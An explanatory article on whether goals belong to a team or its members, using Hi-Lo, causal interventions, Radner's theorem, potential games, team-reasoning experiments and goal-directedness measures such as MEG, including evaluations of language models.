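# Does a Goal Belong to the Team or to Its Members? Causal and Behavioral Tests

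## What it means to place a goal in a team or in its members

Collective agency is the capacity of a group to act as a single agent with a goal of its own. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about which groups have it and how an observer could tell. People often ascribe goals to groups, saying that a country wants a treaty or that a company is trying to enter a new market. Yet countries and companies act only through the people in them, and those people may want something else. Someone who attributes a goal to the group when it belongs to the members, or the reverse, may wrongly predict how they will respond when circumstances change. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) also raises the possibility that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent whose goals differ from those of every system in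 it.

A member is one of the decision-makers in a group. A team is the members considered together, whether or not they share a reward.

### Two players and one reward

Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. Both receive the same payoff, called a shared reward, which depends on the combination of their choices, called their joint action.

| | Second player chooses 0 | Second player chooses 1 |
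|---|---|---|
| First player chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First player chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, each gets 1 if both choose 0, and otherwise they get nothing. Thomas Schelling introduced this kind of game, and Michael Bacharach later named it (Gold and Colman, 2018, *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*).

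An observer could count one, two or three agents here. In a team-level description, the pair is one agent that picks among four options: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In a member-level description, the two players are separate agents, and each picks between two options in light of what the other does. Someone who thinks both descriptions are correct might count three agents, the two players and the pair.

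Gold and Colman express the difference as two questions a player could ask, "What do I want?" and "What do we want?" In team reasoning, the theory they defend, a player who asks the second question looks for the outcome that is best for the group and then does their part in it. Team reasoning is a theory of how people think. A team-level description doesn't require players to think this way, since it could fit the behavior of two players who have never thought of themselves as a team.

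### Utility, best responses and equilibrium

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a modeller treats the agent as maximizing that number. For Hi-Lo, the function is U(1,1) = 2, U(0,0) = 1 and U(0,1) = U(1,0) = 0. The same function can be assigned to the team, which maximizes it by choosing a pair of actions, or to each member, who chooses only their own action.

Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish utility functions from the things in the world they rate. If one agent wants more bicycles and another wants fewer, their utility functions score the same quantity, the number of bicycles, in different ways. When chance affects the outcome, an agent maximizes expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

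A decision rule, often called a policy, maps what an agent observes to what it does. "Take an umbrella if it is raining" is a decision rule. The players in Hi-Lo observe nothing before they act, so each player's rule is just a choice of 0 or 1, or a probability of choosing 1.

A best response is a decision rule that maximizes a member's expected utility while the others' rules stay fixed. If the member's rule is r and the others' rules are s, then r is a best response to s when

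E[U(r, s)] ≥ E[U(r′, s)] for every alternative rule r′.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of decision rules, each a best response to the rest. In a standard example, "battle of the sexes", two people want to spend the evening together but differ about where. If both go to the opera, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go to the football match, the payoffs swap. If they go to different places, both get nothing. Both going to the opera is an equilibrium because either person would get nothing by switching alone, and both going to the football match is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, the first person picks the opera with probability 2/3 and the second picks it with probability 1/3, and neither can gain by changing their own probability.

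So a game can have several equilibria, as Hi-Lo does, and the definition gives no way to choose among them. Equilibrium is a member-level idea because it is defined by changes one player could make alone. The team-level counterpart is the team optimum, the joint action with the highest shared reward. Battle of the sexes has no team optimum in this sense because its players do not share a reward. Defining one would require deciding how to weigh one player's payoff against the other's.

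### Causal models and two kinds of intervention

Payoffs and equilibria describe one fixed situation. To work out what would happen if the situation changed, we need a causal model. This model lists variables and gives each one an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and possibly chance. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the rest unchanged.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a firm that sets a price to maximize profit. To use invented numbers, suppose the firm has no costs and its monthly sales equal 100 minus the price. Profit is price times sales, and it peaks at a price of 50, where the firm sells 50 units and earns 2,500. Then customers become twice as sensitive to price, so sales equal 100 minus twice the price. If the firm learns of this before setting its price, it will charge 25, sell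 50 units and earn 1,250. If it learns only afterwards, it will have already set the price at 50 and will sell nothing that month.

The firm that learned in time faced a mechanism intervention, which changes how a variable depends on its causes and lets agents adapt their decision rules to the change. The firm that learned too late faced an object-level intervention, which sets one variable's value after decision rules are fixed. With the price stuck at 50, the late shift in demand amounts to setting that month's sales to zero. Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of a mechanism intervention as lasting many rounds, long enough for the agent to learn about it, and of an object-level intervention as happening in a single round after learning has settled.

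*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal version, which distinguishes interventions made before policies are chosen from those made after. Every variable in the model has a companion variable that represents how it depends on its causes. The companion of sales is the demand curve, and the companion of price is the firm's decision rule. An arrow from the demand curve to the decision rule means that the firm would price differently if demand were different. The model of a firm that charges 50 out of habit has no such arrow, although in an ordinary month the firm looks the same as one that charges 50 for the sake of profit.

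Teams add a complication because news may reach only some members. For example, the sales office may know that demand has shifted while the factory carries on as before. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to such cases by letting each agent base its decision on the interventions visible to it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who count football teams and governments among the possible agents, point out that agency also depends on which variables a model includes. Their example is a man who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. Similarly, a model of Hi-Lo with a single variable for the joint action cannot represent the members as separate agents, even if they choose independently.

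### When prediction justifies a goal

Behavioral tests rely on Dennett's (1981) account, in *True Believers*, of when an observer may say that something has a goal. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that any system for which it reliably yields many correct predictions really does have beliefs and desires. He accepted that the stance can be applied to anything, but argued that it doesn't always help us predict. We could describe a lectern as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, but we already knew it would stay there and chose the desire to fit. The stance helps a great deal with a chess computer, because only a few of its many legal moves are reasonable.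 An observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it then predicts is an objective matter.

Jørgensen and colleagues note that any behavior maximizes a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. This is a mathematical version of the lectern example. Attributing such a goal never leads to a false prediction or a useful one. Attributing a goal is useful only if it rules out some behavior that would otherwise have been possible.

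Dennett also allowed that two rival interpretations of one person might do about equally well, and wrote that the presence of one pattern does not rule out another. He was discussing individuals, but if the same is true of groups, a team and each of its members could have goals at the same time.

Philosophers disagree about whether the stance helps predict what groups do. Tollefsen (2002), in *Organizations as true believers*, extended Dennett's idea to organizations. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, argues that treating groups as agents will often not help. When a group votes on several connected propositions, members have an incentive to misreport their views on the ones they care less about in order to win on the others. The group can then end up with false beliefs, and an observer who models it as a rational believer will predict badly. Moen still judges the stance by how well it predicts,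 so the objection has to be tested with evidence about particular groups. A more sweeping reply is that all talk of what a group believes is a useful fiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls this reply common but unappealing to philosophers in the field.

These tests concern behavior and causal structure. They leave open whether a group is conscious and whether anyone should hold it morally responsible, and Jørgensen and colleagues say that rational, goal-driven behavior may not be all there is to agency. Many philosophers require more. Michael Bratman holds that people who act together must each intend that they do so and that their detailed plans fit together. If two people each intend that they paint the house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, they do not yet share an intention. Christian List and Philip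 Pettit require that the group itself have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates Pettit's view with three colleagues deciding whether to take a train. They agree to board only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails just one condition, a different one for each colleague, so all three are against boarding. But a two-to-one majority thinks each condition is met, so the group boards if it bases its decision on those majorities. Pettit takes such cases as evidence that a group can have a mind of its own. Critics reply that the members' wish to keep the group consistent may explain the result.

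Another example in the same article, from John Searle, helps show why causal structure matters as well as behavior. People scattered about a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as part of an outdoor dance performance. Searle located the difference in the runners' intentions, which a record of their movements would not reveal. Some of this difference would show if there were no rain, because the people who ran for shelter would have stayed on the grass, while the dancers would still have run.

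### Three claims and four verdicts

Discussions of teams often conflate three claims: that a designer gave the team a reward, that each member pursues that reward, and that the team pursues it. An engineer who trains two robots on one score may go from saying "we reward them for the score" to saying "they want a high score" without noticing that the claim is now about the robots rather than the engineers.

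A designer's actions are part of a system's history. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat goes on switching as before. Its designers would probably have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it adapts, but the thermostat alone does not. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behavior according to the rewards it receives. The training process counts as an agent by their definition, but the finished program, whose decision rule no longer changes, generally does not. A team trained on a shared reward therefore may or may not pursue that reward after training.

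If we set the designer aside, a goal can belong to the team, the members, both or neither, because the claims about the team and the members can each be true or false. The payoff table of Hi-Lo is compatible with all four verdicts because it doesn't show how the players choose.

In *Planning for Collective Agency*, Butterfill (2016) describes two friends who agree to paint a bridge red and do it together. The verdict "both" fits this case. Butterfill contrasts the friends with two strangers who each decide to paint the same bridge red, start at opposite ends, and find out about each other only when they meet in the middle. Each stranger has the goal, but Butterfill denies that they exercise collective agency, so the verdict is "members". The difference could also show in behavior. If the bridge needed scraping first, one friend could scrape while the other painted, whereas each stranger,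 expecting no help, would have to do both jobs.

As an example of a goal that belongs to the team but not to its members, Jørgensen and colleagues describe a learning program with two parts. One part, the actor, chooses actions to get a high score from the other part, the critic. The critic is trained to make its scores match the rewards that actually arrive, whether those are high or low. Neither part maximizes the reward, yet the program as a whole behaves like a single agent that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a human parallel, in which the United States funds physics to win the space race, and a graduate student living on that money does rocket research while caring only about a career and a mortgage.

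The remaining verdict is "neither". In another of Butterfill's cases, commuters crowd into an elevator and their combined weight breaks it. No commuter is trying to break it, and nothing about the crowd suggests that it is trying to either. Each commuter does want to reach another floor, and the verdict for that goal would be "members".

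## When a shared reward makes the two levels predict the same behavior

Both players in Hi-Lo receive the same payoff, but it still matters whether we model them as one agent or two, because two agents can get stuck on the worse of the two matching choices. Suppose both choose 0 and each gets 1. If either player alone switches to 1, the choices no longer match and both get nothing. This makes (0,0) a member-by-member optimum, a joint choice that no single member can improve by changing their own part. The same is true of (1,1), where a lone switch would cut the payoff from 2 to 0, but only (1,1) is also the team optimum.

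When the reward is shared, a member-by-member optimum is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Hi-Lo has a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses 1 with probability 1/3. If one player does this, the other's average reward is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 for choosing 1 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for choosing 0, so neither choice is better. Both players would do better at (0,0), where the reward is 1.

### Raising the payoff from 2 to 10

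A team-level description of Hi-Lo predicts (1,1). A member-level description predicts one of the equilibria but doesn't determine which. Jørgensen and colleagues, who leave out randomized choices, use this difference (one solution for a single agent, two for the members) to show that a single best-responding agent cannot replace two best-responding members in this game.

Suppose someone raises the payoff of (1,1) from 2 to 10 and tells both players before they choose. This is a mechanism intervention because the players can adapt to it. A team-level agent still plays (1,1). Two best-responding members who have settled on (0,0) may stay there, because each still compares getting 1 by staying with getting 0 by moving alone. The pair now gives up 9 instead of 1 by staying, but neither member's comparison includes that loss.

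If the pair stays at (0,0), it is not maximizing the shared reward as a team. We learn less if it moves to (1,1), because best-responding members might also move if each is unsure what the other will do. When (1,1) pays 2, a member should choose 1 if the other has more than a 1/3 chance of choosing 1. When (1,1) pays 10, any chance above 1/11 is enough.

Raising the payoff doesn't help us distinguish the two descriptions when a pair already plays (1,1), since both allow the pair to stay there. We could instead lower the payoff of (1,1) to 0.5. A team-level agent would then switch to (0,0), where the payoff is 1, while best-responding members might stay at (1,1) because a member who switched alone would get 0 instead of 0.5.

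### Radner's theorem

In some games with a shared reward, members cannot get stuck in this way. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied such games in their theory of teams. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (Radner, 1959) describes a team problem as having two or more decisions, which can depend on different information, and a single, partly random payoff. Team theorists call a member-by-member optimum "person-by-person optimal".

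Radner proved in 1962 that under certain conditions such an optimum is also a team optimum. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, state the theorem for a team that minimizes a cost. For a team that maximizes a reward, the conditions are:

- The reward is a concave and differentiable function of the joint action, whatever the state of the world (except in cases with probability zero). Concave means that if we move in a straight line from one joint action to another, the reward never dips below the straight line between the two rewards.
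- The expected reward has a finite upper bound.
- The expected reward is locally finite at the members' decision rules, meaning roughly that it stays finite if the rules change slightly.
- The rules are stationary: the expected reward is finite and, given what each member has observed, a tiny change in that member's action has no first-order effect on it.
- Information is static, so no member's action affects what another member observes.

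If the reward is smooth and each member can adjust their action a little in either direction, a member-by-member optimum is normally stationary, meaning that a small change in any one member's action has no first-order effect on the reward. If it did, that member could increase the reward by moving one way or the other.

To see why the theorem holds, take the case where nobody observes anything. Let a be the stationary joint action and b any other. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

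U(b) ≤ U(a) + Σ (∂U/∂aᵢ)(bᵢ − aᵢ).

Stationarity makes every slope in the sum zero, so U(b) ≤ U(a). No joint action is therefore better than a, even one that requires several members to change their actions at once. When members observe different things, the same argument works with expected values. Member i's term still averages to zero, because any alternative rule for member i can use only what member i observes, and the expected slope given that information is zero.

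As an example, let two members choose efforts a₁ and a₂ toward a target of 10, with the shared reward

U = −(a₁ + a₂ − 10)² − a₁² − a₂².

The reward falls with the square of the shortfall and with the square of each effort. If member 1 takes a₂ as given, the slope of U in a₁ is zero when 2a₁ + a₂ = 10. For member 2, the condition is a₁ + 2a₂ = 10. Together these give a₁ = a₂ = 10/3. A single agent choosing both numbers would set the same two slopes to zero and get the same answer. Members who start elsewhere and take turns choosing their best responses also approach it. For example, if member 1 starts at 0, member 2 chooses 5, then member 1 moves to 2.5, member 2 to 3.75, and so on.

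The obvious interventions don't distinguish the team-level description from the member-level one here. If the target rises to 16, both descriptions predict 16/3 for each member. If someone holds a₁ at 0 and lets the rest adapt, both predict a₂ = 5.

A fair team-level description must let each part of the joint action depend only on the information that its member has. Suppose the target is 10 or 16 with equal chance, and only member 1 learns which before acting. At the member-by-member optimum, member 2 always chooses 13/3, while member 1 chooses 17/6 if the target is 10 and 35/6 if it is 16. By Radner's theorem, no other pair of rules does better when only member 1 knows the target. A single agent who knew the target would choose 10/3 or 16/3 for both efforts and would get 1.5 more reward on average. So a team that gets less reward than this agent may still be maximizing its reward given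 what its members know.

### Where the theorem fails

Hi-Lo has no smooth range of actions, but we can create one by letting the players choose probabilities p and q of playing 1. The expected reward is then 3pq − p − q + 1, which isn't concave. If both players raise their probabilities together from 0 to 1, the expected reward drops from 1 to 2/3 at the equilibrium p = q = 1/3, then climbs to 2. The equilibrium is stationary, since the slopes in p and q are both zero there, but it is not a maximum.

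A shared reward that is concave but not smooth can also make the two levels predict different behavior. Suppose a glue needs equal amounts of resin and hardener. One member can supply up to 10 liters of resin, another can supply up to 10 liters of hardener, and the reward is the smaller of the two amounts. This reward is concave but has a kink wherever the amounts are equal. If both supply 3 liters, neither can increase the reward alone, though together they could raise it to 10.

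Sanjari and Yüksel study teams with infinitely many members, whose cost function is an average over all members. A change by any finite number of members leaves that average the same, so being a member-by-member optimum is a very weak condition for such teams. They prove that, under extra conditions, the best rules for finite teams converge to a team optimum for the infinite team as the finite teams grow.

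Other researchers have loosened Radner's conditions. Sanjari and Yüksel report that Krainak and colleagues replaced local finiteness, which fails in some applications, with a condition that is easier to meet. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) shows that the cost need not be convex in every state of the world, as long as it is convex on average given everything the members collectively observe.

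### A team-level objective without a shared reward

Members with different payoffs can also behave as if they were maximizing one function. Monderer and Shapley (1996) named games in which this happens potential games. A game has an exact potential if some function P of the joint action changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes their action. In a game with a shared reward, the reward is a potential. But Yildiz (2024) notes in *Potential Games* that players in a potential game may have considerable conflict.

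Take two firms that make the same product and choose quantities q₁ and q₂. Price minus cost per unit is 12 − q₁ − q₂, so the first firm's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), and likewise for the second. The first firm's best response satisfies 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, the second's satisfies 12 − q₁ − 2q₂ = 0, and the equilibrium is 4 units each. Each firm earns 16. The same two equations locate the peak of

P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

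Joint profit peaks at a different output, a total of 6 units. If the firms made 3 each, they would earn 18 each. But either firm could earn 20 by raising its output to 4 while the other stayed at 3. P would rise by the same 2, from 45 to 47, while the other firm's profit would fall from 18 to 15 and joint profit would fall from 36 to 35.

Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, asked when competing firms act as though a single agent were maximizing a "fictitious" objective. She derived the conditions under which equilibria look the same to an observer as the solution to a single maximization problem, and showed that equilibria that are not maxima of this objective are generically unstable. Similar reasoning counts against the mixed equilibrium of Hi-Lo, because if one player's probability of choosing 1 rises slightly above 1/3, the other's best response is to choose 1 for certain.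 It doesn't count against (0,0), where a small change in one player's probabilities leaves the other's best response the same.

P predicts the firms' behavior well, but it isn't anyone's goal. If demand rises so that the margin is 15 − q₁ − q₂, maximizing P with 15 in place of 12 correctly gives 5 units each. However, P equals joint profit plus q₁q₂, and neither firm cares about the product of the two quantities. Both would prefer producing 3 units each to 4 units each, although P is lower there. If the firms merged, the new owner would cut total output to 6, whereas an agent maximizing P would keep it at 8.

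P also omits anything a firm cares about but cannot affect. Suppose a government paid the first firm 5 for every unit the second firm sold. The first firm would then want its rival to sell more, but its best response and P would stay the same.

The prisoner's dilemma, another of Yildiz's examples, shows more clearly that a potential can differ from the players' preferences. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A potential for this game is 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect. It is highest at mutual defection, which both players like less than mutual cooperation. A potential is a team-level goal only in the limited sense that it summarizes what the members will do while they choose separately. It can be a bad guide to what they would do if they could choose together.

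### Asking "what should we do?"

Team reasoning, in which players ask what "we" want, could explain how members who choose separately still reach the team optimum. Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold developed the theory. A player can use it to decide what to do only if exactly one joint action has the highest collective payoff.

Standard game theory has difficulty justifying (1,1) in Hi-Lo. *Explaining Strategic Coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) explains that the first player has a reason to choose 1 only if there is a reason to expect the second player to choose it, and the second player is in the same position. Caring about each other doesn't help. If each player counts both players' payoffs as their own, (1,1) is worth 4 and (0,0) is worth 2, but the structure of the game is the same. Yet in experiments cited in the paper, more than 96% of players coordinated on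 the better outcome.

When people coordinate on 1 in Hi-Lo, that isn't enough to show that they use team reasoning, because simpler accounts predict the same choice. In level-k theory, a level-1 player assumes that the other player chooses at random. Choosing 1 then yields 1 on average and choosing 0 yields 1/2, so the level-1 player chooses 1. A level-2 player expects this and also chooses 1. Two such players would fit the team-level description of Hi-Lo without using team reasoning. Cognitive hierarchy theory, which is closely related, makes the same prediction.

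Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, used games with three options to tell the accounts apart. In one game, two players each pick one of three circles and are paid only if they pick the same one. Two of the circles pay 10 to each player and the third pays 9 to each. Nothing obvious distinguishes the two 10s, so players who aim for a 10 will match only about half the time and average about 5. Team reasoners should therefore pick the 9, while level-1 players should pick one of the 10s.

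In the experiment, 126 students at the University of Trento played 18 games of this type, with no feedback until the end and payment for one game chosen at random. The two theories made opposite predictions in nine of the games, and in those the share of players who picked the team-optimal circle ranged from 1.6% to 88.9%. Random choice would give 33%. The lowest share came in a game whose circles paid (10,9), (9,10) and (8,7). The highest came in a game where the team-optimal circle paid both players equally and each of the others favored one player. Team reasoning also predicted choices poorly in the game with two 10s and a 9.

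Most of the students therefore fit level-k theory in some games and team reasoning in others. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people use both kinds of reasoning and that features of the game affect which one they use. Players were more likely to choose the team optimum when it paid them equally, and less likely when both alternatives would have paid everyone more if the players had matched.

Colman and colleagues had 68 people play 12 games. In four of them, players had four options, each predicted by a different theory. Level-1 reasoning accounted for 46% of the choices in these four games, team reasoning for 27%, strong Stackelberg reasoning for 18% and level-2 reasoning for 9%. A player who uses strong Stackelberg reasoning chooses as if the other player could foresee the choice and would give the best reply, which is similar to the first-mover rationality of Jørgensen and colleagues.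 Since random choice would give each theory 25%, the 27% is weak evidence for team reasoning. Faillo and colleagues suspect that such large payoff tables were too hard for the players. The players' payoffs also differed in these games, and the experimenters assumed that the team's goal was to maximize the sum of the payoffs. A player who used team reasoning but cared about equality could have chosen differently.

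Other results are more favorable to team reasoning. In one version of the stag hunt, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 8 and the other player nothing. Level-k theory predicts defection at every level above random choice, yet 79% of players cooperated in an experiment that Colman and colleagues cite. Strong Stackelberg reasoning also predicts cooperation, so this result is stronger evidence against level-k theory than for team reasoning. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2016) tested team reasoning against best-response explanations in games where level-k players would miss the team optimum, and the results supported team reasoning.

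Colman and colleagues think the main problem with team reasoning is that it conflicts with the meaning of utility in game theory. A player's utility is supposed to cover everything the player cares about, including other people's welfare. A theory in which players maximize the group's payoff instead of their own utility therefore drops the assumption that people do the best they can by their own standards. They favor strong Stackelberg reasoning on theoretical grounds because it keeps this assumption. They also note that experimental payoffs are sums of money, which leave out concern for others, so experiments can still test whether people reason as a team.

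Team reasoning also faces the original problem of expectations, because a player has no reason to reason as a team unless the other player is likely to do the same. Bacharach addressed this by supposing that each player reasons as a team with some probability ω, known to both, and does so only if ω is high enough for this to raise the expected collective payoff. If a pair has settled on (0,0), a player who doesn't reason as a team plays 0. If team reasoners play 1, each player's expected payoff in Hi-Lo is 2ω² + (1 − ω)², compared with 1 if everyone plays 0. Playing 1 is better only if ω is above 2/3. When the payoff of (1,1) rises to 10, the threshold falls to 2/11. So even players who are willing to reason as a team might stay at (0,0) when (1,1) pays 2, and leave when it pays 10.

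## Scoring how well a goal predicts the team and each member

Dennett judged an attributed goal by how well it predicts behavior, and several researchers have turned that test into a calculation for single agents. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that none of these earlier definitions formally covers collective agents, so anyone who applies them to Hi-Lo must settle some questions the original papers leave open.

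### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways to explain a system's behavior. The system can be treated as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, which chooses outputs that serve a goal. Any system can be described either way, but one description is often simpler. A falling stone is more simply explained by Newton's laws than by a desire to reach the ground, which would not explain the stone's curved path. For the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is far simpler than a long list of network weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

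Orseau and colleagues treat the two hypotheses as equally likely beforehand and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible devices. In the most general version, a device that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so complicated devices contribute little to the average. To allow for mistakes, the calculation assumes that each agent picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and it averages over ε.

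The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. In this world, a device reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis was about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis. A route to the blue balloon that took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough also favored the agent hypothesis. Running in circles and following walls favored the device hypothesis. Neither hypothesis predicted 100 random moves well, but the device hypothesis came out ahead, with 92% probability.

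In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. It looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change goals, and then it looked strongly like an agent. Whether something looks like an agent therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how much better than chance a goal predicts behavior.

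A utility function alone does not predict exactly what an agent will do, because the agent may be good or bad at maximizing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that some decision rule could attain. For each level, they take the rule with the highest entropy, meaning the most random rule that attains it. This adds no assumption about the agent beyond how well it does. Together, these rules form the maximum entropy policy set. For a single decision, each has the form

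m(a | s) = exp(β·E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | a′, s]),

where s is what the agent observes, a is its action, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the rule favors better actions. At β = 0 the rule is random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. A negative β favors worse actions.

The score of an observed decision rule π with n available actions is

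MEG(π) = max over m of E_π[log m(a | s) − log(1/n)].

We score the goal by finding the rule in the set that best predicts the observed behavior, then subtracting how well a random guess would predict that behavior from how well the rule does. If there are several decisions, we add up the differences. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats.

The paper's main example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The rule that best predicts the mouse gives an 80% chance of going toward the cheese, which requires β = log 2. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69.

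MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has several useful properties:

- Scale invariance: multiplying the utility function by a nonzero number or adding a constant leaves the score the same, because β adjusts to compensate.
- Bounds: the score for one decision lies between 0 and log n. Random behavior scores 0, and always taking a uniquely best action scores log n.
- No score without influence: if the decisions cannot affect the utility, the score is 0.

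The nonzero number in the first property can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure isn't accidental either, but mention that one could give a negative score to any behavior that does worse than chance.

### The scores in Hi-Lo

The Hi-Lo figures here are new calculations using MacDermott and colleagues' formula, since they do not score Hi-Lo themselves. The team's score treats the joint action as one choice among four. Each member's score holds the other member's choice fixed and treats the member's action as a choice between two. The goal is the shared reward in every case.

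| The pair always plays | Team's score | Each member's score |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | log 4 = 1.386 | log 2 = 0.693 |
| (0,0) | 0.044 | log 2 = 0.693 |

At (1,1), the team and both members take their uniquely best option, so each gets its highest possible score. The team's maximum is twice a member's only because the team has four options instead of two, so its higher score isn't evidence that the goal belongs more to the team than to its members.

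At (0,0), each member is still playing its only best response, so it gets the full score. But for a team that could choose any joint action, (0,0) is a mediocre choice, with a reward of 1 compared with 0.75 on average for random play and 2 for the best choice. The best-predicting rule must also have an average reward of 1, so β = log √2 ≈ 0.35. That rule gives (1,1) a probability of 0.369, (0,0) a probability of 0.261, and each mismatch 0.185. A higher β would shift probability toward (1,1), and a lower β would shift it toward the mismatches. A random guess gives (0,0) a probability of 0.25, so the team's score is log(0.261/0.25) = 0.044, which means the shared reward barely helps predict what the team does.

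The team's score depends on how we represent the joint choice. If we record only whether the players both chose 1, both chose 0 or failed to match, there are three options, with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0. Choosing among them at random gives an average payoff of 1, the same as the pair gets at (0,0), so the team's score drops to 0. If we instead keep two separate choices and require them to be independent, the team scores about 0.31 at (0,0). Oddly, the rule that predicts best in this case has each player choosing 1 about 42% of the time, which gives a lower average payoff than random play, even though the pair's actual payoff is higher than random play's.

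Because the score has no minus sign, players can also score high by reliably choosing their worst available action. If one player always plays 0 and the other always plays 1, both get nothing, yet each scores 0.693. The team also scores 0.693, far more than it does at (0,0).

The method of Orseau and colleagues gives different answers from MEG for the members. Suppose the pair plays (1,1) ten times in a row, the shared reward is the only goal considered, and devices cannot react to anything because the players observe nothing. For the team, the agent hypothesis is then 26 times as probable as the device hypothesis. If the pair instead plays (0,0) ten times, the device hypothesis is about 2,300 times as probable. For each member, the two hypotheses are equally probable in both cases, since "always plays 0" predicts a string of zeros exactly as well as "wants the reward, given that the other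 plays 0". MEG gives each member the maximum score because it compares the goal with random choice, and a habit also predicts the member's actions better than random choice does.

### Lack of a goal or lack of ability

A low score may mean that a system lacks the goal or that it is bad at pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticize MEG and similar measures for mixing the two. Their alternative compares a system's actual reward with what it could have earned by making full use of its abilities:

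GD = (actual reward − random reward) / (best reward with those abilities − random reward).

Researchers had language models build towers from blocks after taking noisy measurements of each block's height, and tested each skill separately to estimate what the models could do. The models, all from early 2025 or earlier, took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most scored below 1, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close.

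In Hi-Lo, this formula agrees with MEG about which level does well at (0,0). Each member gets (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1, and the team gets (1 − 0.75)/(2 − 0.75) = 0.2. But we get 0.2 only by assuming that the pair can coordinate on (1,1). If the players cannot communicate and each has good reason to expect a 0, we could say that the team lacks the ability rather than the goal. We would then have to lower the denominator, which would raise the team's score. Everitt and colleagues infer ability from subtasks, but we cannot test coordination in one member at a time.

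Members may also fail because they misperceive their situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a grid. They also trained a small network to use the model's internal activity to reconstruct its map of its own position, the goal and the walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that misperception caused some of the errors, but two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Simple changes to the model's internal activity also did not reliably change its moves.

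Arghal and colleagues studied one agent at a time. A similar analysis of Hi-Lo might show whether a player at (0,0) represents the other as likely to play 0. If so, playing 0 would make sense as a member's best response. If it expected the other to play 1 and still played 0, its choice would be harder to explain as pursuing the reward at all.

### Almost any behavior fits some goal

The scores so far take the shared reward as the goal. If we can choose any utility function, a pair that always plays (0,0) gets the full 1.386, because we can say its goal is to play (0,0).

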